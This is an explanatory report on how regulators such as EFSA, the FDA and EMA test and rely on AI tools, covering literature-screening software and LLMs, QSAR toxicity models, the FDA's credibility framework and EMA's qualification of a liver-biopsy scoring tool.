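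Cavalli then checked what the four missed papers contained, which few tests do. The experts had rejected three of them after reading them in full. The fourth, about injecting baker's yeast under the skin, contained nothing that could change the species' status. The program would have missed two of the four if paired with one of the reviewers, and three if paired with the other. Still, 35 relevant papers are a small sample, and with 31 found, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

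Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2020) describe similar tests on three more groups of bacteria in a later edition of the *Update*. After the tests, EFSA used the program on the next batch of papers in each group, alongside one human reviewer.

EFSA's most recent detailed account, *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (Ardizzone, Barizzone and colleagues, 2026), concerns organisms altered by new genomic techniques such as CRISPR. The team used DistillerSR as the second reviewer and another person to settle disagreements. Two earlier rounds had given them 4,472 references, 122 of them relevant. They trained the program 15 times on random samples that included 80% of the relevant references, and each time tested it on the rest. Sensitivity was above 92% and specificity about 94%. Each test included only about 24 relevant references, so a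 sensitivity of 92% means the program missed roughly two of them.

The table shows how many relevant papers the program rejected in each test or live search.

| Search | Papers | Kept by people but rejected by the program | Relevant after full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeasts, test | 1,210 | 4 | 1 |
| *Bifidobacterium*, test | 270 | 4 | 0 |
| *Lactobacillus*, test | 620 | 4 | 2 |
| *Lactococcus*, test | 165 | 0 | 0 |
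| *Bifidobacterium*, live | 253 | 1 | 0 |
| *Lactobacillus*, live | 661 | 2 | 0 |
| *Lactococcus*, live | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| New techniques in plants, live | 650 | 12 | 1 |
| New techniques in microorganisms, live | 597 | 2 | 0 |
| New techniques in animals, live | About 720 | 6 | 4 |

For animals, EFSA prints a total of 597 papers, the same as for microorganisms, but its disagreement rate of 4.7% implies about 720.

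None of these papers would have changed EFSA's conclusions, but in the 2026 search the program did worse on the papers that mattered most. EFSA discussed eight studies in detail with its experts: three plant studies, one microorganism study and four animal studies. The program had rejected one of the plant studies. It had also rejected four relevant animal papers, but Ardizzone and colleagues do not make clear whether these were the four discussed with the experts. If they were, the program alone would have missed five of the eight studies. The human reviewer caught the papers the program missed, which is a strong reason to keep a human reviewer.

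Ardizzone and colleagues call the use of AI successful because the person and the program disagreed on only 3.4% to 6.6% of decisions. Like overall accuracy, that rate means little when so few papers are relevant. Reviewers had kept only 2.7% of the references in the earlier rounds, so a program that rejected everything would probably have had a lower disagreement rate than DistillerSR. The third reviewer's decisions are better evidence. They favored the human in 74 of the 97 disagreements and the program in the other 23, so the program corrected some human mistakes.

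A paper that both the human and the program reject gets no further check. EFSA accepted a greater risk of missing relevant papers in the 2020 QPS round, when the program alone pre-screened the papers on yeasts and *Bacillus* and two experts screened only those it had kept. Nobody could count the relevant papers it missed, and the only published test for yeasts had found four misses in 35 papers. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* argues that a model in this role needs perfect sensitivity, because a study it rejects may be lost for good. A more cautious approach keeps every paper that either the person or the model selects, which finds more relevant studies but creates more reading.

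### Where the 50% comes from

EFSA has made two claims about its screening tool. Cavalli's 2020 slides described it with the phrase "replace one out of two human experts", which Verloo (2021) repeated to the Management Board in *Human-centric Artificial Intelligence in regulatory science*. Six months later, Verloo (2022) instead wrote "savings of 50%" in a nearly identical diagram in *Thematic Discussion on Systematic Literature Review and the use of AI*. Spill (2023) used the same wording in *EFSA Roadmap to AI*, which also gives a budget of €4.6 million for the AI roadmaps until 2027.

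None of these presentations reports how long anyone spent screening. The 50% looks like simple arithmetic. If two people normally read every abstract and a program replaces one of them, the number of human readings falls by half. That is a reasonable upper limit for the saving at this step. It leaves out the time staff spend preparing the tool and settling disagreements, and the extra papers the program sends to the next step.

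Those extra papers can add a lot of work. In the yeast test, replacing one reviewer would have saved 1,210 readings, but the program kept 238 papers that both reviewers together had rejected. If all 238 went forward and each took more than about five times as long as a first reading, the saving would disappear. Something like this happened when EFSA first used the program live. Yeasts and *Bacillus* made up 58% of the records in that round but 95% of the articles that reached full-text reading (467 of 492), and EFSA attributed the high numbers to the machine learning. Only 2 of the 199 *Bacillus* articles raised a potential safety concern.

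The case for replacing a reviewer is stronger than the case for a 50% saving, partly because second reviewers are less consistent than one might expect. In an example from Cavalli, two people screened 370 papers and agreed on 70% of them. They would have agreed on about half by chance, given how many papers each kept.

*Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, an independent test of the same software published in 2019, reported much less favourable results. The program replaced one human screener in each of five teams, which found 78% of the relevant studies on average, the same as single reviewers without the program. The program alone found 14%. Training data probably explains much of the difference from EFSA's results, since EFSA's classifiers were trained on years of decisions about almost the same question. A new assessment, such as the one of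 sucralose, has no such archive. EFSA's results therefore support using the program as a second reviewer in searches that EFSA repeats, but are weaker evidence for using it in one-off reviews.

EFSA also commissioned an early project at Hasselt University, described in UHasselt's *Project R-7363*, on how machine learning could make its literature reviews faster and more uniform. Spill later announced a manual for AI screening in DistillerSR. In academic food safety research, Bouzembrak, Gavai and colleagues compared eight kinds of classifier, alone and in combination, in *Automatic classification of literature in systematic reviews on food safety*.

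### LLMs as screeners

The most impressive results for LLMs come from otto-SR, developed by a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reported that otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while the traditional method, in which two people screen each study, found 81.7%. Specificity was almost the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the traditional method.

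A revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the test used 32,357 citations from five existing reviews and treated the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts as the correct answers. The people compared with otto-SR were graduate-level researchers, who may have known less about each subject than an EFSA working group would. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR screened with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and extracted data with o3-mini, both models from early 2025, and was still not publicly available in 2026.

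The difference could be large for EFSA. Spill describes a typical EFSA review as starting with 20,000 to 30,000 papers and narrowing them to 200 or 300, and then to 20 or 30. If 250 of 25,000 papers were relevant, otto-SR would miss about 8 of them at its tested rate, while human reviewers would miss about 46 at theirs. Otto-SR would also keep about 520 irrelevant papers, some 50 more than human reviewers would. These figures assume that a system tested on medical reviews would do as well on toxicology.

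That assumption is risky because the same model can perform very differently on other reviews. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, the model otto-SR used for screening, found an average of 69% of the relevant papers in software engineering reviews, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o found 74%. Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in 2026, missed 52% of the relevant papers in a related comparison, so a newer model does not guarantee better screening. The gap between GPT-4.1's two scores, 96.7% and 69%, must come from something other than the model, such as the prompts, the clarity of the criteria, the abstracts or the quality of the human labels. An agency that approves a model because of its published score may get much worse results from it.

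Results from other recent tests also vary widely. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, published in August 2026, tested three models on five reviews, after refining the prompts to favour recall. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 each found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 saved more work but found only 77% to 89% of the relevant studies. A month later, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reported recall of 67.5% for Llama 3.3 and 80% for Llama 4 Scout, and concluded that neither model should exclude studies on its own. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these tests may describe software that an agency would no longer choose.

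*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, an earlier and larger test, tried six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 abstracts, the best precision, the share of kept abstracts that were relevant, was 92.7%. On the full search results, with 119,695 records, the best combinations of model and prompt had a precision of between 0.4% and 9.6%. At 0.4%, a reviewer has to read 250 kept abstracts for every relevant one. Sensitivity, the share of relevant abstracts that were kept, stayed higher, at between 75.6% and 100%. Precision fell because relevant abstracts are much rarer in a full search, so an agency should test a screening tool on the full results of one of its own searches, irrelevant papers included.

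### Data extraction and risk of bias

Once a study is in the review, someone has to copy out its results. Otto-SR correctly copied 93.1% of 4,495 data points from 495 studies, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. Reviewers determined the correct answers without knowing whether each answer came from a person or the system, which is a stronger standard than trusting the original reviews. If a team took ten figures from each of the 27 animal studies behind the sucralose opinion, these rates would produce about 19 errors from otto-SR and 55 from people. An error in the dose of the decisive rat study would matter more than several in the others, so, as in screening, a single accuracy figure does not show how serious the errors are.

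Most other extraction tests are weaker. They have used a single model, a small or restricted dataset, or a single run, according to *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, published in April 2026. In several, an LLM graded its own output and may have repeated its misreadings when grading, so the reported accuracy may be too high.

EFSA's closest study is *Exploring the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for extracting and integrating data*, which it commissioned to try AI tools in six case studies on new approach methodologies. These methods assess safety without new animal tests and include computer models and experiments on cells. Their results are hard to combine by hand because they come in many formats and vary in quality. The tools were meant to find these results in the literature and link them into networks that trace how a chemical's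 first effect on a molecule leads to harm. They could help throughout the process, but in practice experts had to be involved in every step. This finding is more cautious than the otto-SR result, but the task is also harder than copying figures from a clinical trial. EFSA has also worked with EPA on a tool that recognises the names of chemicals, species and other things in text so that software can extract the data around those names.

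The next task is judging risk of bias, the likelihood that a study's design distorted its result. *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review* noted in 2025 that LLMs had done this badly in earlier tests on clinical trials. Otto-SR did much better on 345 studies from 12 reviews. The measure was Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Otto-SR scored 0.98 with a standard checklist for randomised trials, 0.95 with one for observational studies and 0.74 with one for diagnostic test studies.

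None of these checklists is meant for animal experiments. Verloo's *Making Sense of Complexity*, an EFSA presentation, shows AI helping to appraise such experiments using nine questions from the US National Toxicology Program. The software produces a summary document as well as the highlighted PDF that EFSA showed its Management Board. One question is whether the researchers assigned animals to doses at random, which a reader can often answer by finding the relevant sentence in the study. Another is whether assessors can be confident in the measurement of exposure, which takes a toxicologist's judgement. The presentation gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether the tool handles the second kind of question as well as the first.

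Human appraisal is an uncertain standard for judging these tools. Hartung, Hoffmann and Whaley (2025), in *Assessing risk of bias in toxicological studies in the era of artificial intelligence*, describe traditional appraisal as often subjective and time-consuming. In the sucralose assessment, reviewers sometimes changed the quality tier that software had calculated from their own ratings. Anyone testing AI on those studies would have to decide whether the original or the revised tier was correct.

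### Errors in the answer key

Nearly every screening test treats human decisions as correct, although the same tests show that people miss many relevant studies. In the test on 23 Cochrane reviews, the best human sensitivity on the balanced set was 77.5%. If the original reviewers missed a relevant study, the test counts it as a false positive when a model includes it and as a correct decision when the model misses it too. Human errors can therefore make a good model look worse than it is and hide mistakes that people and models share.

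The last part of the otto-SR study suggests how large this problem might be. The team used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 citations. It identified 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. Some of the extra studies may have been newer than the original reviews. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Two people checked every discrepancy, which takes a lot of work but is far more informative than counting every difference from the original review as the system's mistake.

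### Tests the model may have seen

An LLM may have been trained on a published review's list of included studies and on articles that discuss the review, which could help it pick the right studies in a test. Its score would then partly reflect memorization, which doesn't help with a question that nobody has reviewed yet. The otto-SR tests carry this risk because they used published reviews, though there is no evidence of how much it affected the results. A classifier trained only on an agency's own labels largely avoids the problem.

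Testing on unfinished reviews is a good safeguard because their answers haven't been published. The August 2026 test of three models included two such reviews alongside two published ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 still found at least 90% of the relevant studies in each. EFSA could do the same with little extra work, since its searches every six months keep producing new papers and human decisions, and it would only have to run the LLM before publishing those decisions.

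### New versions and repeated runs

A test result applies to one version of a model with one prompt. Suppliers update and withdraw models, and an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. A panel that has to explain its evidence would find it awkward if a model kept a study in one run and rejected it in the next. Most tests report a single run, but *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) set out to measure this variation by putting ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Thinking through complete passes of the same 1,131 records.

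SOP_058 requires staff to re-register a system after it changes but does not require them to retest it. Staff could compare each new version with the old one in an afternoon, using a fixed set of a few thousand abstracts that includes the hardest ones from past opinions. They would have to keep that set private, or developers might train future models on it.

### Whether the conclusion changes

A missed study or a wrong figure matters to the public only if it changes what an agency concludes. Otto-SR is one of the few systems that researchers have tested for effects on conclusions. After people checked its work on the 12 Cochrane reviews, two combined results became statistically significant and one lost its significance, so a quarter of the reviews changed in a way that might affect medical advice. These results reflect the work of both the system and its checkers, and new studies may account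 for some of the changes.

EFSA asked a simpler version of the question when it checked whether the papers its program had missed could change the status of a yeast or bacterium. None could, but most of those searches find little to worry about, so even a mediocre program would usually not change the conclusion. A harder test would use a finished opinion whose conclusion depended on a few studies. Staff could screen the 3,228 sucralose references again with a program, remove any studies it rejected, and ask experts who had not worked on the opinion whether the remaining evidence still supported the limit of 15 mg and the refusal to clear the bakery use. This would take expert time, which EFSA is short of, but a panel would learn more about the risk of relying on the software from a handful of such tests on opinions with narrow margins than from another sensitivity figure from clinical reviews.

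## Formal validation of models that predict harm

EFSA can test a screening program by comparing its results with those of people who read the same abstracts. Models that predict toxicity are harder to test, because agencies mostly use them for chemicals that have no laboratory results. Developers test them on chemicals with known results, and regulators then have to decide how far that performance applies to a new chemical. Toxicologists have had rules for this decision for over twenty years, and medicines agencies have recently begun to write similar ones for AI in general.

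### From a molecule to a probability

A QSAR model starts from a chemical's structure, which the user enters as a drawing or a line of text. Software converts the structure into descriptors, which are numbers such as the molecule's weight, how readily it dissolves in fat, and how often a certain group of atoms occurs in it. The developer takes chemicals that laboratories have already tested and fits a formula that links their descriptors to their results. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chemical damages DNA, a common formula is:

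probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a descriptor, and the fitting procedure sets a and the weights b. In an invented model, z = −3 + 4x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the molecule contains a certain reactive group and 0 otherwise, and x₂ measures how well the molecule dissolves in fat. A molecule with the group and a fat solubility of 2 gets z = 2 and a probability of 88%. Without the group, z is −2 and the probability falls to 12%. Many newer models use random forests or neural networks, which can capture more complicated patterns but are harder to explain than a short list of weights.

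All these models rely on the assumption that similar molecules have similar effects. That is often true, but there are exceptions. Methanol differs from ethanol by only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, yet a small amount of it can blind a person. The experiments behind a model also have to measure the same thing. *Guidance document on the impact of water treatment processes on residues*, which covers chemicals in drinking water, warns that test protocols vary widely, so reliable models are limited to one narrow endpoint, such as a specific effect on one organ.

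A model's applicability domain, the range of chemicals it can handle reliably, is easy to define when all the chemicals share a feature. *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment* gives the example of a model built only for methacrylates, a family of chemicals used to make plastics. For broader models, developers define the domain statistically, for instance by measuring how far a new molecule lies from the nearest training chemicals. Without such a check, a model trained on small, chlorine-free molecules will produce a number for a chlorinated sugar such as sucralose without flagging it as outside the domain.

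### Judging the model and the prediction

The usual standard for QSAR models comes from a 2002 workshop in Setubal, Portugal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also publishes the standard guidelines for animal tests, adopted the workshop's principles with some changes. According to *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology*, EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) later drew on these principles in their own guidance.

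| OECD principle | What an assessor would ask about a DNA damage model |
|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | Which laboratory test does the model predict? |
| An unambiguous algorithm | Could someone else get the same result from the same structure? |
| A defined applicability domain | For which chemicals does it work? |
| Appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity | How well does it fit its training data, does it change much if some of them are removed, and how well does it predict new chemicals? |
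| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | Is there a chemical reason why these structures would damage DNA? |

The words "if possible" leave room for neural networks whose reasoning nobody can fully explain.

A model can satisfy all five principles and still be wrong about a particular chemical. EFSA's *Guidance on the establishment of the residue definition for dietary risk assessment*, which covers pesticides, therefore sets four conditions for relying on a prediction about DNA damage. The model must be valid, it must apply to the chemical with enough reliability, its endpoint must be relevant, and the documentation must be good.

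In 2023 the OECD extended this approach in its QSAR Assessment Framework, which gives regulators a checklist for individual predictions as well as for models. An assessor checks that the user entered the right structure, that the chemical lies within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that the result suits the regulatory purpose. For the chlorinated furanone in the sucralose opinion, an assessor might judge reliability by looking at how well the model predicted similar furanones. The result would not be suitable for setting a safe daily intake, because a yes-or-no prediction contains no dose.

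The framework also covers conclusions drawn from several predictions. The models agreed about the furanone, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they were trained on data from the same experiments. An assessor can check for this only if the developers name their data. *Toward In Silico NAMs Analysis of Thyroid Disruption Leading to Developmental Neurotoxicity*, a 2026 review of models, applied the framework's criteria to published work and marked each criterion as fulfilled or not. The criteria included whether the developers had named their data source and described the experimental conditions.

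Companies do not always supply such details. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company that wants to keep using certain hazardous substances must analyse the alternatives, and some companies use QSAR predictions for this. *Multi-Strategy Assessment of Different Uses of QSAR under REACH Analysis of Alternatives* found that the applications it examined contained no information on several of the criteria for judging a prediction. ECHA had given these applicants little formal guidance, so poor instructions may explain the gaps just as well as carelessness.

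### Software against repeated animal tests

Toxicologists have long done read-across by hand to fill data gaps. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues automated it on a large scale and compared the results with the consistency of animal tests. Their software calculates how similar two molecules are by dividing the number of structural features they share by the total number of distinct features found in the two. If two molecules have 80 distinct features between them and share 60, their similarity is 0.75.

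The more elaborate version of the model describes each chemical by 74 properties. *The Exposome*, a later paper from the same research group, explains that this version then adds the same 74 properties for the most similar chemical that tested positive and the most similar one that tested negative. Machine learning turns these 222 numbers into a probability that the chemical being assessed is hazardous.

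The comparison covered six kinds of test: short-term poisoning by mouth and through the skin, eye irritation, skin irritation, skin allergy and mutations. To measure how consistent the animal tests were, Luechtefeld's team found chemicals that laboratories had tested more than once and counted how often the results agreed. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, an article by one of the study's authors, reports that the repeated animal tests had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 81%, compared with 87% for the software. The gap in sensitivity was wider, at 69% for the animal tests and 89% for the software.

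These figures also imply that the software raised more false alarms. With balanced accuracy of 87% and sensitivity of 89%, its specificity must be about 85%, compared with about 93% for the animal tests. Among 1,000 chemicals of which 100 are hazardous, the software would find 89 of the hazardous ones and a repeated animal test 69, but the software would also flag about 135 harmless chemicals and the animal test about 63. The software is therefore better suited to a first screen, where missing a hazard is usually worse than running an unnecessary laboratory test, than to justifying a ban.

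Alexander Tropsha and other QSAR specialists criticised the study in a letter to the same journal in 2019. Luechtefeld's team replied that the critics had missed the difference between their method and traditional QSAR. Whichever side was right about the method, the headline claim that software "beats" animal testing is stronger than the comparison can support. Both scores measure agreement with other animal results, so both methods can be scored as correct for calling a chemical safe when it harms people but not rats. The animal scores may also be too low if laboratories tend to repeat tests whose results looked doubtful.

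The team tested the software by cross-validation, which means hiding some of the chemicals in a database, training on the rest and predicting the hidden ones. This gave the software another advantage, because many hidden chemicals probably had close relatives in the training data, which a new kind of molecule would not have. The six tests also did not include long-term feeding studies like the one that set the reference point for sucralose. The developers had a commercial interest too, since they worked with the testing company UL and founded a spin-off, ToxTrack. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it gives agencies a good reason to run their own tests.

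Some of these problems affect the whole field. In *Guidance for good practice in the application of machine learning*, Belfield, Cronin and colleagues (2023) warn that machine learning models in QSAR are statistically powerful but often hard to reproduce, interpret and generalise.

Several newer tools help users judge when and why a prediction deserves trust. *AlvaQSAR*, a web platform from 2026, combines its predictions with checks of the applicability domain. The models in the thyroid review each predict one step in the process by which a chemical disturbs thyroid hormones and harms a child's developing brain, and laboratories can test such steps separately. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, a 2025 appraisal of new EFSA guidance, reports that grouping chemicals by their effects on cells and genes often gives more reliable predictions than grouping them by structure alone. Grouping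 by effects could help with pairs like methanol and ethanol, but it requires cell tests first.

Dose remains a weak point. Luechtefeld's group has added potency estimates to its model, but *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes these estimates as "non-validated". Hazard characterisation depends on potency, so for now the model is mainly useful for hazard identification.

### The FDA's seven steps

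The OECD principles apply to models that work from chemical structure. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a more general procedure for any AI model that produces evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI that helps discover drugs or write applications. The document is a nonbinding draft. It had not been finalized by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a technology company's guide. The FDA says the approach is consistent with how its staff already review applications that involve AI, so the draft status may matter less than it seems.

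The FDA illustrates the procedure with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after taking the drug. The company now wants to use a model to predict each person's risk from their characteristics and laboratory values, so that people at low risk can go home.

Step 1 is to define the question: which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay in hospital? Step 2 is to define the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering the question. In this case, the model's output alone determines who goes home.

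Step 3 rates the model risk from model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be. Both are high for Drug A, because nothing else informs the decision and a participant could die at home, so the model risk is high. In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right volume of medicine. A wrong volume could also have serious consequences, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch as well, so the model influence is low and the model risk is medium.

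The guidance does not cover food. By the same ratings, though, the structural alert for sucralose had little influence because laboratory tests were also available. The furanone prediction had a lot of influence because there were no such tests.

The FDA's examples stop at step 3, so the numbers for the remaining steps are invented. In step 4 the company writes a plan that describes the model, its training data and how it will be tested. The test data must be independent of the training data, for example from a different trial. Suppose the company chooses a trial with 1,000 participants, of whom 40 had the reaction. It might set a passing score in advance, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%.

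In step 5 the company runs the test. The model labels 600 people as low risk, including two of the 40 who had the reaction. It correctly identifies the other 38, a sensitivity of 95%. The FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and with only 40 cases the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 99%. Step 6 is a report on the results and any departures from the plan.

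In step 7 the company and the FDA decide whether the model is good enough for its context of use. Of the 600 people sent home, two (one in 300) would have had a life-threatening reaction at home. The guidance sets no limit for this, so someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a second blood test. It can also test the model more thoroughly, add training data, introduce safeguards such as remote monitoring, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use.

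Reducing the model's influence is probably the option that takes the least work and the easiest one to claim without achieving. If a doctor has to approve each discharge, the model is no longer the only basis for the decision, but its influence hasn't changed if the doctor approves whatever it suggests. The FDA partly addresses this by asking developers to test the "human-AI team", and not just the model, when a person is involved.

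### What EMA accepted for liver biopsies

EMA has published a detailed example of such a test. In February 2025, its human medicines committee adopted a favourable opinion on AIM-NASH, PathAI's tool for scoring liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (formerly NASH), a fatty liver disease. It was EMA's first such opinion on an AI-based method. The committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in applications for MASH drugs, according to the VPH Institute's reprint of EMA's announcement, *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*.

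Pathologists grade four features of a liver biopsy: fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), ballooning, or swollen cells (0–2), and fibrosis, or scarring (0–4). Researchers use the grades to help decide who can join a trial and whether the drug has worked. Pathologists often disagree about the grades, which makes it harder to detect a drug's effect.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built and tested the tool. For training, 76 pathologists provided 116,346 annotations of biopsy images. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) gave the number of pathologists as 59. The final test used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two panels, each with two expert liver pathologists and a third to break ties, set the reference grades. Eight other liver pathologists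 then graded biopsies without the tool, at least three per case, and six experts graded them with it.

PathAI measured agreement with the panels by weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average difference in grades / average difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two readers differ by 0.4 grades on average and chance alone would produce a difference of 0.8, kappa is 0.5. For the tool to pass, kappa for pathologists using it could be at most 0.1 lower than for those working without it, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

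| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The tool helped with inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists agree on least, but made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. When three sites scanned the same slides, the tool's grades agreed 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature, while pairs of pathologists agreed on 45% to 70% of cases.

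This is a stronger test than most AI tools in regulation have had, but it has limits. PathAI chose the panel members partly based on their earlier work for the company. The tool was compared with single pathologists, but in trials the tool and one pathologist are meant to replace a panel, which would be a harder comparison. In an exploratory comparison with panel-style grades, the tool did slightly worse but stayed within the margin. It missed the margin when separating patients with little or no fibrosis from the rest, and fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis.

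### What the pathologist still decides

EMA describes the tool as an aid to the pathologist, not a substitute. The pathologist checks that the sample is good enough, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each of the tool's four grades. However, PathAI's proposed workflow, which EMA found acceptable, limits when the pathologist can reject a grade. If the pathologist's grade is within one point of the tool's, the tool's grade stands. If the grades differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's grade is final.

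In the test, the pathologists' scores evidently differed from the tool's by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in fewer than 2%. The pathologists could therefore rarely change a grade, which probably explains why the last two columns of the table are almost identical. Human review changed the kappa by at most 0.017.

PathAI's reason for the rule is that individual pathologists are inconsistent, and letting each of them change grades by a point would bring back the variation that the tool removes. Pairs of pathologists grading the same slides did agree more with the tool, with kappas of 0.91 to 1, compared with −0.05 to 0.74 without it. But pathologists who all accept the tool's grade will agree even if it is wrong. A one-point difference can also matter a great deal, because an improvement of one fibrosis stage can be enough for a trial to count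 a patient as having responded to a drug.

The choice of reader can change a trial's result. The original reading of biopsies from a trial of the drug pegbelfermin found no statistically significant benefit, but PathAI's tool found one when it reread them without a pathologist. EMA took such re-analyses as a sign that the tool makes results clearer without introducing bias. This is plausible because less random error makes a real effect easier to detect, but the re-analysis alone cannot show which reading was right. EMA advises companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on who graded the rejected slides.

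The pathologist's main contribution is therefore to catch bad samples, other diseases and gross errors. These checks are useful, especially for slides unlike any in the training data, but they amount to a much smaller role than "accepting or rejecting" each grade suggests. A pathologist who signs a case may be signing a grade they would have put one point higher or lower.

### Relying on a model for something else

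EMA's opinion covers one version of the tool, images from one type of scanner, and certain uses in MASH trials. A hospital could not rely on the opinion to diagnose patients with the tool, because medical device law governs that use. A drug company also cannot assume that the opinion covers later versions. EMA has no procedure for updating such an opinion, so the company must use its drug application to document even minor changes to the tool, and major changes may require a new opinion.

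For medicines, a company that wants to use a model in a new way must justify that use, in line with EMA's general rule that companies answer for their models. Responsibility is less clear when an agency reuses a model itself. Suppose EFSA bought a QSAR model that had passed a good test and used it to choose which food chemicals to examine first. If a panel later used the same model to declare an impurity safe, a missed hazard would matter much more, but the model's published accuracy would be the same. Under the OECD framework, the assessor should check that the result suits the new purpose, but the framework doesn't specify who answers for the conclusion if that check is wrong. At EFSA the panel would, so it is important that its members know what the original test covered.

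Governments can also decide by law whether a method is acceptable. Luechtefeld's group reports that Australia has included the group's read-across method in new chemicals legislation. This gives companies more certainty about when they may use the method, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

### From the laboratory to the border

Many food safety models are not yet at the stage where anyone has to decide whether to rely on them. Researchers at Wageningen University and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reviewed 161 studies of AI in food safety published up to April 2024. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO, Wageningen Researchers Review Broad Range of AI Food Safety Applications* (2026) gives the breakdown.

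| Subject | Studies | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes | 56 | Detecting *Salmonella*, *E. coli* or *Listeria* |
| Chemicals | 40 | Detecting pesticides, drug residues, mould toxins or heavy metals |
| Fraud and authenticity | 27 | Checking food with light-based sensors or electronic noses |
| Outbreaks | 9 | Finding sources and forecasting |
| Other | 29 | Early warnings, spoilage, recalls and border checks |

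Of the 96 studies on microbes and chemicals, 53 aimed to make laboratory tests faster, cheaper or more accurate. Those tests measure what is in a food, whereas a QSAR model predicts what a substance would do to the people who eat it.

The magazine's account does not give the number of tools tried outside a laboratory, but it reports that few studies looked at AI inside food businesses, perhaps because companies keep such work confidential. FAO's related report, *Artificial intelligence for food safety*, describes real uses in five countries, including detecting pathogens and choosing which imports to sample. In *AI-Driven Food Fraud Detection Systems*, Meneses Quelal, Pilamunga Hurtado and Burbano Pulles (2026) distinguish detecting fraud in a laboratory from preventing it in practice, and examine the obstacles to moving tools from one to the other.

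The rarity of dangerous samples is one likely obstacle. Most food samples contain little contamination, so a model can recognise safe food very well and still do badly on the few samples above the legal limit. As with abstract screening, testing on a balanced set of samples can hide this problem.

A border inspection model described in the Wageningen review did well under real conditions. The consignments it flagged broke the rules up to three times as often as randomly sampled ones. Random sampling is a fair baseline because inspectors might otherwise use it. However, the comparison doesn't show how many bad consignments the model missed. To find that out, inspectors would have to keep opening some of the consignments it doesn't flag.

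## Reports on the FDA's assistant Elsa

In draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to test their AI models on independent data. The agency's own staff use an LLM assistant called Elsa, but the FDA's announcements about it don't describe a comparable test. Outsiders have had to judge Elsa's accuracy mainly from officials' remarks and employees' anonymous comments to journalists.

### From pilot to launch

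Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that Elsa began as CDER GPT, a program from the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER). On 8 May 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that scientific reviewers had completed a pilot of generative AI. He told every centre to start using it immediately, with "full integration" by the end of June. The announcement (FDA, 2025) quoted Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in CDER, who said he could now do review tasks "in minutes that used to take three days". *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm King & Spalding, observed that the announcement omitted when the pilot started, which centres took part, how many products it covered and what would have counted as success.

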